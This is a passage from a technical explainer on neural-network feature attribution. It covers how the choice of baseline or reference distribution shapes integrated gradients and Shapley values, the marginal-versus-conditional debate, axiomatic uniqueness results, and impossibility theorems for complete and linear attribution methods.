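| Shapley Flow | Credit for each arrow of a causal graph | Output | Baseline or reference distribution | Yes, across any cut of the graph |

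## How the reference distribution changes the answer

For $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the integrated gradients scores from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1). The function is still sensitive to $x_1$ on the line from (1, 0) to (1, 1), where its slope in $x_1$ averages 1/2, but $x_1$ scores 0 because it stays constant along that line.

Shapley values with a single baseline also give a feature a score of 0 when its actual value equals its baseline value, however heavily the network relies on that feature. Switching the feature on replaces the baseline value with an identical one, so the network's output doesn't change.

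The effect also appears in trained networks. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues, who trained a network to estimate a year's global mean temperature from a temperature map. With a baseline of zero, the scores divided up the difference between 15.4°C and 0°C and were spread broadly over the tropics and subtropics. With the average map of 1850–1880 as the baseline, they divided up the warming between the pre-industrial period and 2022 and highlighted land and midlatitude oceans. With the 2025 map, the difference was only 0.3°C, and the scores were small. Higgs and colleagues consider all three baselines physically defensible.

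### What the usual references compare and hide

| Reference | The scores compare the prediction with | Features that get little or no credit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, such as a black image | The output for an input of zeros | Those with the value zero, such as black pixels |
| Mean of the data | The output for an average input | Those close to their average |
| Blurred copy of the image | The output for the same scene without fine detail | Even areas that blurring leaves unchanged |
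| Training data | The average output over the training data | Those with a value that most of the data share |
| Chosen subgroup | The average output in that subgroup | Those that the whole subgroup shares with the explained input |
| Undecided prediction | The output for an altered input on which the network favours no class | Those that stayed the same in the altered input |

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) examines how a black baseline affects the credit given to dark pixels. It applies DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values that passes scores back through a network layer by layer, to a network that classifies small photographs with 75.56 percent accuracy. With one all-black baseline, dark pixels received little credit even though the photograph contained many of them. With 1,000 random training images as baselines,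 they received a large share. Integrated gradients and one other method showed the same bias against dark pixels. Chen and colleagues call the map from 1,000 baselines more sensible, but they judged this by eye.

In tabular data, zero may be an ordinary value. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a column that codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3. A zero baseline would compare every row with category 0, and rows in that category would always get an attribution of 0 for the column. Data preparation can also change what zero means. Many programs subtract each column's average before training, so zero then stands for the average.

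An average input may not resemble any real case. If two features are always both 0 or both 1, equally often, their mean (1/2, 1/2) never occurs. The function $x_1x_2$ equals 1/4 at that mean but averages 1/2 over the data. Attribution scores computed against the mean input therefore have a different total from scores computed against the whole distribution. The totals agree when the function is linear, which networks rarely are.

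A blurred baseline suits images, where neighbouring pixels are related. Table columns have no natural order, so Haug and colleagues blurred each row under 1,000 different column orders and averaged the results.

Expected gradients uses the training data as its reference. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, write the score as

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - r_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(r + \alpha(x - r)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

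Each random draw picks one baseline $r$ and one point on the line from that baseline to the input, so it needs only one gradient. If (0, 0) and (1, 0) are equally likely baselines, the scores of $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) are (1/4, 3/4), the average of the two earlier answers. A baseline that has the same value as the input for a feature contributes nothing to that feature's score. If 99 percent of the training data share that value, the other 1 percent determine the whole score.

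Using a subgroup as the reference distribution narrows the comparison. Chen and colleagues trained a network on a US health survey to predict death within fifteen years, then explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. When he was compared with the general population, age and sex had the largest scores. When he was compared with other older men, sex had a score of zero, age scored lower, and physical activity scored much higher. The man was physically active, which is less common among older men than in the general population.

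One can also deliberately exclude a feature from the attribution by giving it the same value in the baseline as in the input. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) suggests comparing a rejected loan applicant with a baseline of the same age, so that the scores cover only what the applicant could change.

### A reference set by the network's output

People choose a black image as the baseline to represent the absence of information, but the network may not treat it that way. Haug and colleagues mention an earlier proposal by Izzo and colleagues to place the baseline on the network's decision boundary instead. In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) apply a similar idea to networks with many classes. Their reference is a prediction that gives each of $C$ classes the same probability, $1/C$.

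A path method still needs an input at the other end of the path, so FRInGe searches for one. It starts from the image and changes it step by step until the network is close to undecided. Each step aims for a prediction on the shortest route from the original prediction $p$ to the even one $q$, measured by the Fisher–Rao distance

$$d(p, q) = 2\arccos\sum_{c}\sqrt{p_c\,q_c}$$

For example, if a two-class network starts at 98 percent for one class, the halfway target is 80 percent, whereas a plain average of 98 and 50 would be 74 percent. FRInGe limits how far each step can move the pixels, aims to limit how much the step changes the prediction, and penalises speckled pixel changes. It then adds up the slopes along the resulting path, as integrated gradients does along a straight line.

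Apart from numerical error, the scores sum to the difference in the class's output between the original image and the last image the search reached. This holds whether or not the network's prediction for that last image is evenly split. Martino and Tschiatschek therefore measure separately how close the final prediction is to an even split. Limiting the pixel changes usually made the sum more accurate but left the final prediction further from even.

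Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six image networks. One of their tests restores pixels to a blurred image in order of score and checks whether the network's confidence rises in line with the scores. FRInGe had the best average on five of the six networks. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.597 and integrated gradients scored 0.443. Blur-IG did best on tests that use only the ranking of pixels, perhaps because its path and the test both use blurring.

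FRInGe also did worse when Martino and Tschiatschek turned off the penalty on speckled changes. Many different images could produce an even prediction, and the step limits and smoothing determine which of them the search finds. FRInGe thus replaces the choice of a baseline with a choice of search settings. Martino and Tschiatschek note that the search could instead target a rival class or a tie between two classes.

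### Marginal and conditional references

A reference distribution $D$ leaves one more choice open for Shapley values. The value of a coalition $S$ can be marginal or conditional:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\bigl[f(x_S, r_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Given a data table, the marginal version takes every row, replaces the columns in $S$ with the values from $x$, and averages the outputs. The conditional version averages only over rows that already match $x$ in those columns. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two give the same result only when the features are independent.

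Suppose that a network computes $f = x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but the two features are always equal in the data. Each is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. At the input (1, 1), the coalitions have these values:

| Features present | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The values differ only when $x_2$ alone is present. The marginal reference then still draws $x_1$ from all the data and gets an average of 1/2. The conditional reference uses only rows where $x_2 = 1$, and in those rows $x_1$ is also 1. Averaging the contributions over the two possible orders gives

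$$\phi^{\text{marg}} = \left(\tfrac12, 0\right), \qquad \phi^{\text{cond}} = \left(\tfrac14, \tfrac14\right)$$

Both pairs of scores sum to 1/2, so completeness doesn't distinguish them. The marginal scores depend on the network's output at (0, 1), an input that never occurs in the data. The conditional scores don't use that input, but they assign half the credit to a feature the network ignores.

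Even a program that uses a "marginal" distribution may either take the absent features together from one row of data or draw each column separately. Sundararajan and Najmi show the difference with the same two equal features and the function $x_1x_2$. Whole rows give an average output of 1/2, while separate columns give 1/4 because they also produce the combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0). At (1, 1), the scores therefore sum to 1/2 with whole rows and 3/4 with separate columns.

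### The dispute over absent features

Dominik Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal reference as an intervention on the model. Changing one number in a network's input leaves the others unchanged, even if the quantities the numbers describe are linked in the world. Drawing absent features independently of the present ones matches this kind of change.

Sundararajan and Najmi give practical reasons to distrust the conditional reference. They trained a linear model on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. Seven of the measurements had a weight of zero in the trained model, but their conditional scores were nonzero. In an audit for discrimination, such a score could lead people to think a model uses a protected characteristic when it doesn't.

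Another of their examples uses the function $100x + y$ and three equally likely rows $(x, y)$: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). At $x = 1$, raising $y$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101 but lowers the conditional score of $y$ from about 16 to about −8. The score falls because it mostly reflects the information $y$ gives about $x$. In these data, $x$ is always 1 when $y = 0$, but is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when $y = 1$.

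Conditional scores are also hard to estimate. If every measurement of a patient is unique in the data, fixing any one of them leaves only that patient's row. The first feature fixed then receives the whole difference, so averaging over orders gives every feature the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi report that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data would give body mass index and sex identical scores. They tried counting patients as matching when they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other, but the scores depended on the width, and they found no clear way to choose one. A better estimate of the conditional distribution could fix this, but unused features would still receive credit.

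The main argument for the conditional reference is that it avoids off-distribution inputs. Higgs and colleagues warn that drawing the features of a physical system independently usually creates impossible states and can produce misleading scores, but they say nobody has yet measured how much this distorts attributions in realistic models of the Earth system. Conditional methods need assumptions about how the features depend on each other, and Higgs and colleagues say the data rarely determine these well.

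The disagreement is sharper for a second network that computes $11x_1 - 10x_2$. On data where the two features are always equal, it gives the same output as $f = x_1$. Its conditional scores at (1, 1) are also the same, (1/4, 1/4), but its marginal scores are (5.5, −5). A defender of the conditional reference can argue that 5.5 and −5 describe behaviour that training never constrained and that no ordinary case would reveal. A defender of the marginal reference can reply that an engineer needs to know about exactly this behaviour, because if a faulty record ever contained (1, 0), the second network would output 11 where the first outputs 1.

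In 2020, Hugh Chen, Joseph Janizek and colleagues argued that the choice depends on whether one wants to be true to the model or true to the data. An engineer looking for faults in the second network would need the marginal scores, whereas a biologist looking for measurements that carry information about a disease may prefer conditional ones. This answer seems right for the duplicate features, where both pairs of scores are correct but describe different things. It is less helpful to someone who wants to be true to the model but doubts that its output on impossible inputs means anything. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* finds problems with both references.

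Higgs and colleagues recommend grouping correlated features. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ count as one feature, that feature scores 1/2 for both networks under both references. But the group score doesn't show which column the network uses, and grouping removes the conflict completely only if the groups are independent. Chen, Lundberg and Lee suggest that a subgroup reference could also help, since mixing an older man's data with other older men's should create fewer implausible people.

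### Experiments that compare references

In 2021, Haug and colleagues tested six references on five data tables, which ranged from 11 columns about criminal defendants to 561 columns of motion-sensor readings. They applied KernelSHAP to a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, and applied integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepLIFT's successor DeepSHAP to a small neural network. For each combination, they replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and recorded how far F1, a measure of classification accuracy, fell.

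No reference did best in every case. A constant, a blurred row, the original row with noise added, and an average of training rows all did well overall. Values drawn uniformly from each column's range and the row furthest from the explained one did worse, often little or no better than a random baseline. Haug and colleagues suspect that these two lie too far from the real data. On the fraud data, all references did about equally well.

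These results are weak grounds for preferring one reference over another. Haug and colleagues standardised the numeric columns, so a constant of zero in those columns was the column average, which could explain why it did well. The test measures how much accuracy falls when noise replaces the chosen features. A reference may give a correct comparison between a person and some other group and still do badly on that test.

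Chen and colleagues tested their subgroup reference by hiding features in order of their scores, replacing each feature with its average value for older men. Scores computed against older men did much better than scores computed against the general population. This result was to be expected, because the test and the better reference used the same comparison group.

Higgs and colleagues studied a case in which the equations behind the data are known exactly. The Lorenz-63 system is a simplified description of a convecting fluid:

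$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac83 z$$

The system's state moves around a two-lobed butterfly shape. A network with three hidden layers was trained on data from a 200,000-step simulation to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead. Its forecasts explained 99.99 percent of the variance in the test data.

They then ran integrated gradients on this network with two baselines. With the average state as the baseline, the two lobes had roughly symmetrical scores. With a state at the far left edge of the left lobe, the scores were close to zero near that edge and grew towards the centre and the right lobe. Higgs and colleagues point out that a feature may look important only because its value is far from the baseline.

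The reference can even make one method resemble another. Higgs and colleagues also computed Shapley values using real states close to the explained one as the reference. The resulting map resembled that of the plain gradient, with high scores for $x$ and $y$ near the centre, where a small push can send the state into the other lobe. This makes sense because comparing a state with nearby ones measures the effect of small changes.

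Higgs and colleagues used the known equations to calculate scores without the network. They took the formulas for the gradient, the gradient times the input, and integrated gradients, and replaced the network's slopes with slopes from the equations. At 500 sampled states, the sizes of each method's scores had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the scores calculated from the equations using the formula for its own family, excluding one outlying method. When the formula was for a different family, the correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33.

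The agreement was poorest in the lobes, where the network's forecasts were most accurate. The gradient is an exact property of the network, so a mismatch there means the network learned slopes that differ from the real system's. Even a perfect attribution method would show this gap between model ground truth and data ground truth.

The equations did not determine which baseline to use. Integrated gradients requires a baseline whether the gradients come from a network or from physics, so the correct result with the average state as the baseline differs from the correct result with the left edge.

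### When the task fixes the reference

Sometimes the question being asked determines the reference. For example, Mei and Lin consider banks that forecast their credit losses repeatedly and need to explain why the forecast changed. The first run's inputs are the baseline, and the second run's inputs are the input to explain. The attribution scores must add up to the difference between the two forecasts.

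Suppose a bank multiplies its loan balance by an expected loss rate. In the first run, a balance of 100 and a rate of 2 percent give a loss of 2. In the second, a balance of 120 and a rate of 3 percent give a loss of 3.6. Analysts often replace one input at a time, but the amount attributed to each input then depends on the order. If the balance is changed first, it accounts for 0.4 of the increase and the rate for 1.2. If the rate is changed first, it accounts for 1.0 and the balance for 0.6. Shapley values average the two orders, so the balance gets 0.5 and the rate gets 1.1, for a total of 1.6.

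A zero baseline would give each input a score of 1.8. Those scores sum to 3.6 and explain why there is any loss, which is not the question here. Mei and Lin make the same point about expected gradients. If the baselines come from a broader set of past runs, the scores explain the difference from the average of those runs rather than from the last one.

Even with a fixed reference, Shapley values require forecasts from mixtures of the two runs, and some mixtures may not work. A new model may need data in a format that the old portfolio file lacks, or managers may have approved an adjustment for only one economic scenario. Mei and Lin recommend combining such inputs into a single feature. Five inputs still require 30 mixed runs in addition to the two original forecasts. Mei and Lin give the formulas and the computation required but report no results from real forecasts.

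Grouping features can also change how the difference is divided among them. Mei and Lin describe a method that switches on all members of a group before moving to the next group. Its scores still sum to the full difference, but they generally differ from ordinary Shapley values.

### What to report, and what data can refute

Higgs and colleagues recommend reporting the baseline with every attribution, and Sarpong and Commey want studies to state all the assumptions behind their scores. For someone else to reproduce and interpret the scores, a report needs to state:

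- the baseline itself, or the population and the number of rows that the method drew from, and how it sampled them;
- the average output under the reference, since the scores explain the difference from it;
- any rescaling of the data, which can turn a zero baseline into an average one;
- for Shapley values, whether the reference is marginal or conditional;
- for a marginal reference, whether absent features came from whole rows or separate columns;
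- for a conditional reference, how the program estimated the distribution, including any smoothing width;
- for a reference defined by the output, the input that the search reached and the network's prediction for it.

Data can refute factual claims about a reference. Anyone with the network can test whether a black image is neutral by running the network on it and checking whether the output favours a class. The average state may be unlike anything in the data, which would refute a claim that it is realistic. Held-out rows can show that a program predicts absent features badly, and a fresh sample of baselines can show that the first sample was too small.

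The attributions (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1) for $x_1x_2$ answer different questions about the same function, so no data could show that one is right and the other wrong. A reference can only be wrong for a particular question, and sometimes adding up the scores reveals the mismatch. Scores that explain what separated Merrick and Taly's rejected loan applicant from accepted applicants must sum to 0.23, the gap between the applicant's output and the average output for accepted applicants. If the scores sum to 0.14, the method has compared the applicant with all applicants instead.

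## What theorems prove about attribution methods

Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so researchers use further axioms to limit how that sum can be divided among the features. An axiom is a property that a method must have for every network and every input. Some theorems show that only one method satisfies a given set of axioms. Others show that no method with certain properties can answer a particular kind of question about a network.

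### Five axioms besides completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients using completeness and the five axioms below. The examples use the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1) unless the table gives other values.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature has a nonzero score | For $x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 1), only $x_1$ differs and the output rises from 0 to 1, so $x_1$ can't score 0 |
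| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output scores 0 | For $f = x_1$, the score of $x_2$ is 0 |
| Linearity | The scores of $af + bg$ are $a$ times the scores of $f$ plus $b$ times the scores of $g$ | If $x_1x_2$ scores (1/2, 1/2) and $x_1$ scores (1, 0), then $x_1x_2 + 2x_1$ scores (5/2, 1/2) |
| Symmetry | Two features score the same if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline | For $x_1x_2$, both features score the same |
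| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input have the same scores | $x$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ have the same score |

The plain gradient violates sensitivity because it is zero wherever the output is flat around the input. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output back through the network layer by layer, violate implementation invariance. They replace gradients with differences between two inputs, and the chain rule doesn't hold for these differences, so their scores depend on how the network computes its output.

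Implementation invariance makes sense for someone who only wants to know how the output depends on the input. Training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and a loan applicant has no reason to care which weights the lender's network has. But the axiom also means that the scores can't be used to distinguish two networks that compute the same outputs through different internal steps.

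Sundararajan and colleagues argued that completeness implies sensitivity. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this is true of integrated gradients, which always gives an unchanged feature a score of 0, but not of every method. For example, a rule that always gives the first feature the whole difference in output is complete. But for $x_1x_2$ with baseline (1, 0) and input (1, 1), it gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, even though only $x_2$ changes.

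### What Shapley's theorem assumes

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proved that only one rule for dividing the payoff of a game satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and additivity (linearity for sums). His axioms concern the game $v$, which assigns a payoff to every coalition of players. A player is a dummy if joining a coalition never changes its payoff. Two players are symmetric if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.

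The reasoning is short for two features. Let $v(\varnothing) = 0$, and let the payoffs be $a$ for the first feature alone, $b$ for the second alone and $c$ for both. This game is the sum of three simpler ones:

- The first pays $a$ whenever feature 1 is present. Feature 2 is a dummy, so completeness gives all of $a$ to feature 1.
- The second pays $b$ whenever feature 2 is present, and all of $b$ goes to feature 2.
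- The third pays $c - a - b$ only when both are present. The features are symmetric, so each gets half.

Additivity then gives

$$\phi_1 = a + \frac{c-a-b}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = b + \frac{c-a-b}{2}$$

The axioms determine every step. The same argument works for more features because every game is a sum of games whose value is zero unless all members of some group are present.

The theorem therefore covers rules that use only the $2^d$ values of $v$. It doesn't cover integrated gradients, which uses gradients that $v$ doesn't contain.

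Shapley values and integrated gradients also use different symmetry axioms. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the features of $x_1^2x_2$ are symmetric in Shapley's sense, because each adds 0 to the output if it is changed from its baseline value first and 1 if it is changed second. They are not symmetric in the table's sense, because swapping them turns the function into $x_2^2x_1$. Integrated gradients can therefore score them 2/3 and 1/3 without breaking its own symmetry axiom. Because of such differences, each method can be the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, even though the two lists sound much the same.

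### Repairing the uniqueness claim for integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for uniqueness with two claims, both of which are wrong as stated. The first is that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The second is that only the straight path also satisfies symmetry.

The first claim comes from a theorem about cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004. The theorem assumes that costs start at zero and never fall when someone's demand rises, and that cost shares are never negative. Networks don't satisfy these conditions. Lundstrom and colleagues show that without them, methods that use paths that double back also satisfy all four axioms. Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, on which each feature moves in one direction from its baseline value to its actual value.

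For example, a path for $x_1x_2$ can go once around the square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The output rises by 1 twice as $x_2$ increases and falls by 1 once as $x_1$ decreases, so the scores are −1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. They sum to 1, so completeness holds. But raising $x_1$ never lowers this function anywhere on the square, so a negative score makes little sense, and no average of monotone paths could produce it.

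Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their actual values. Only monotone path methods and averages of them satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy. The proof adds a linear function to the network, steep enough that the output never falls anywhere between baseline and input. Friedman's theorem then applies, and linearity allows them to subtract the added function's contribution. The theorem is first proved for smooth functions, and a second version extends it to networks with ReLU units wherever the scores exist.

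Shapley values are one of these averages, so the theorem doesn't single out integrated gradients. Nobody has yet settled whether a method can satisfy the original four axioms without being an average of paths of any kind.

Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas refuted the second claim in 2021. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal baseline values and equal actual values. A method can follow the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others and still satisfy the axiom.

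*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) closes this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires that scores stay the same when units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. This prevents a path method from using a differently shaped path for each input. Among methods that use a single monotone path, only integrated gradients satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

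Their other characterisations don't assume a path method. Two of them use conditions that Shapley values fail, for example on $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$ at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 64. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 16 and 48, while their Shapley values are 19 and 45.

- Proportionality requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores be proportional to the features' values. Here this means a ratio of 1 to 3, which only integrated gradients gives. The full list of axioms is linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality.
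- Symmetric monotonicity compares scores per unit of change in the feature. If the output is never steeper in one feature than in another anywhere between baseline and input, the first feature's score per unit can't be higher. Here the slopes are equal everywhere, so the scores per unit have to be equal. Integrated gradients gives 16 and 16, whereas Shapley values give 19 and 15. For smooth functions, this condition singles out integrated gradients when combined with completeness, dummy and linearity.

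The last characterisation assumes that when a function is a simple product of powers of its features, each feature's share is its power divided by the sum of all the powers. With a zero baseline, the first feature in $x_1^{100}x_2$ therefore gets 100/101 of the total, whereas Shapley values divide the total equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the equal division naive and their own equitable. Someone could disagree because both factors are equally necessary for a nonzero product, and the theorem doesn't settle this because it assumes the division they prefer.

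Even when a theorem proves that an attribution method is unique, its scores may be undefined or unstable. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the partial derivatives are undefined everywhere on the line between the two points, so integrated gradients has no value. Lundstrom and colleagues also prove that in a network with ReLU units, a tiny change in the input can cause a disproportionately large change in the scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that one attribution method is best for every purpose.

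### The axioms don't choose the reference

Shapley's theorem applies once $v$ has been defined. The main point of "The many Shapley values" is that the marginal and conditional references define two different games, each with its own unique Shapley value. In the earlier example of two features that are always equal, the network ignores $x_2$, but $x_2$ has a conditional score of 1/4. It is not a dummy in the conditional game, because knowing its value raises the expected output. The scores therefore satisfy Shapley's dummy axiom but violate the version in the table.

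The characterisations of integrated gradients also take the baseline as given. They hold for a black image, the average image and a blurred copy of the input. Lundstrom and colleagues extend several axioms to baselines drawn from a distribution. Their symmetry axiom applies to two features only if swapping the features' baseline values leaves the distribution unchanged. The extended axioms limit how a method may use a distribution but don't favour one distribution over another.

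Choosing an attribution method involves choosing a reference as well as which axioms to keep. Two people who agree on every axiom can get different scores because they chose different references. Sarpong and Commey describe the choice between methods only as a choice of which axioms to keep.

Dropping the reference altogether conflicts with other axioms. If the scores had to sum to the output itself rather than to a difference, a network that always outputs 1 would need scores that sum to 1, but the dummy axiom requires every score to be 0. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) similarly finds completeness and sensitivity too restrictive. It keeps only linearity and starts from functions that equal 1 in some region and 0 elsewhere, for which it takes the right explanation to be clear. Sums of such functions can approximate any continuous model, so adding up their attributions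 gives an attribution for the whole model. The result then depends on whether the explanations of these simple functions are right.

### Why complete and linear scores can't reveal local behaviour

A feature can have a positive score even when raising it would lower the output, though people often read a positive score as a sign of the opposite. For example, the function $f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ is 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 1$. Because $x$ is the only feature, every complete method gives it a score of +1. But the slope at $x = 1$ is $3 - 4 = -1$. Raising $x$ to 1.1 lowers the output to 0.88, and lowering $x$ to 0.9 raises it to 1.08.

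Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024). They treat interpreting a score as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know how the output behaves when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value. The null hypothesis is one behaviour, such as a rising output, and the alternative is another, such as a falling output. The user sees only the attribution and rejects the null hypothesis with probability $h$, which can depend on the scores in any way.

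Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that satisfy the null hypothesis, that the user correctly keeps it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that satisfy the alternative, that the user correctly rejects the null hypothesis. (It has nothing to do with the sensitivity axiom.) Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

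A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule for interpreting the attribution scores does better than guessing in the worst case. This result applies to integrated gradients and to Shapley values with a marginal reference distribution.

In this theorem, "linear" means only that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

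- The feature can take values on both sides of its current value, and some of the reference distribution lies outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. A single baseline, such as a black pixel, must lie outside it.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions with the chosen behaviour inside the neighbourhood and simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

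For a model that uses only feature $j$, completeness requires the feature's score to equal the output at $x$ minus the average output under the reference distribution. In the proof, the model stays the same near $x$ but is changed farther away, where some of the baselines lie, so that the average gives any desired score. Two models with opposite behaviour near $x$ can therefore have the same attribution.

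The functions $x$ and $3x - 2x^2$ are such a pair. At $x = 1$ with baseline 0, both get an attribution of +1, but the first function rises and the second falls within 0.25 of the input. Suppose a user who sees +1 concludes with probability $h$ that the output falls. The user is right about the first function with probability $1 - h$ and about the second with probability $h$. Specificity is therefore at most $1 - h$ and sensitivity at most $h$, so their sum is at most 1.

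Conversely, two models can be identical near $x$ and have very different scores because they differ near the baseline, so looking at a smaller neighbourhood doesn't help these methods. But Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient detects without error whether the output responds to a feature.

The theorem applies to two practical tasks. The first is algorithmic recourse, which means telling people what to change to get a better decision. A positive score doesn't show which direction of change would help. The second is finding spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that should not affect the diagnosis. Even if such a feature gets a score of 0, the network may still be using it.

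Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patient survival. The proof doesn't cover this case directly, because it needs features that take a range of values, and a rule is either in force or not. But the inference can fail for such features too. If the output is 1 when exactly one of two rules is in force and 0 otherwise, then when both are in force, each has a Shapley value of 0, even though removing either one changes the output.

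Integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity, so the theorem doesn't show that the axioms contradict one another. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless describe the result as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

### Experiments on trained networks

A theorem about all possible networks does not show whether training produces the troublesome ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the two tasks on five data tables (wine, credit approval, chess positions, proteins and the age of abalone) and three image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). For each data set, they trained ten networks from different random starts and explained each network's predictions on 20 test examples.

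The researchers obtained the correct answers by running the network on 20 copies of the example, moving one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction. For recourse, they checked whether the average output was higher when the feature rose or when it fell. For spurious features, they checked whether the output varied more than it did for 80 percent of comparable features. They then compared correct detections with false alarms at 40 thresholds for the score above which a user would draw a conclusion.

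In almost every experiment by Bilodeau and colleagues, integrated gradients and SHAP, which they used to compute Shapley values, were close to chance. Three local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data: the gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input; and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input. On images, all methods were close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simpler, and that their slopes therefore better predicted how the output would change.

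Part of the failure on the recourse task comes from counting a high score as evidence that raising the feature raises the output. For $f = 2x$ with baseline $r = 0$, an input of −1 gets a score of −2, although raising $x$ raises the output. A user who knows the baseline can divide the score by $x - r$ to recover the correct slope of 2. The test omits this step, so Shapley values would do badly even for a linear model if the inputs were spread evenly around the average. This may also explain why integrated gradients generally did worse with the average as its baseline than with each feature's minimum, since $x - r$ is never negative with the minimum. The results are good evidence against a common way of interpreting the scores but weaker evidence that the scores contain no local information.

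### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the network on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a feature affects the output within a distance $\delta$, one can try $n$ random values in that range and see whether the output changes. Suppose that the slope is never steeper than $L$ and that the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the range. The output must then also differ from its original value for a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side of that point. A random value falls in this stretch with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, which gives

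$$\text{specificity} = 1, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a 1 percent change in output and a 5 percent change in the feature, each try succeeds with probability 0.4, so five tries detect the effect 92 percent of the time. Detection takes many more runs when several features have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90 percent. The increase is expected if each try has to succeed in all ten features at once, since 0.4 to the tenth power is about one in 9,500.

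That is still fewer than the roughly 100,000 runs that exact Shapley values need for ten features and 100 baselines. But the guarantee requires a known limit on the slope, and the answer covers only the range and the size of change the user specified.

### How far the impossibility result reaches

One objection is that the bound concerns the worst case. Specificity and sensitivity are minimums over all models in a class, so a single misleading pair is enough to reach the bound. A user who knows more about the network can do better. For example, a lender that has built a network whose output can't fall as missed payments increase knows the direction of the effect without any attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that such knowledge helps but reply that misleading pairs are plentiful and simple, and that users rarely know in advance whether their network is an exception.

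They also give an average-case result for the functions $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the score and the slope have opposite signs between 25 and 50 percent of the time if the average of $r^n$ under the reference lies between 1/2 and 1. This range holds if the baselines also average zero, but the stated condition alone isn't sufficient, because even the average error rate depends heavily on the reference. For $n = 2$ and baselines of 0.8 and −0.8 with equal probability, the signs differ about 31 percent of the time. With the single baseline 0.8, which gives the same average of $r^2$, they differ only about 2 percent of the time.

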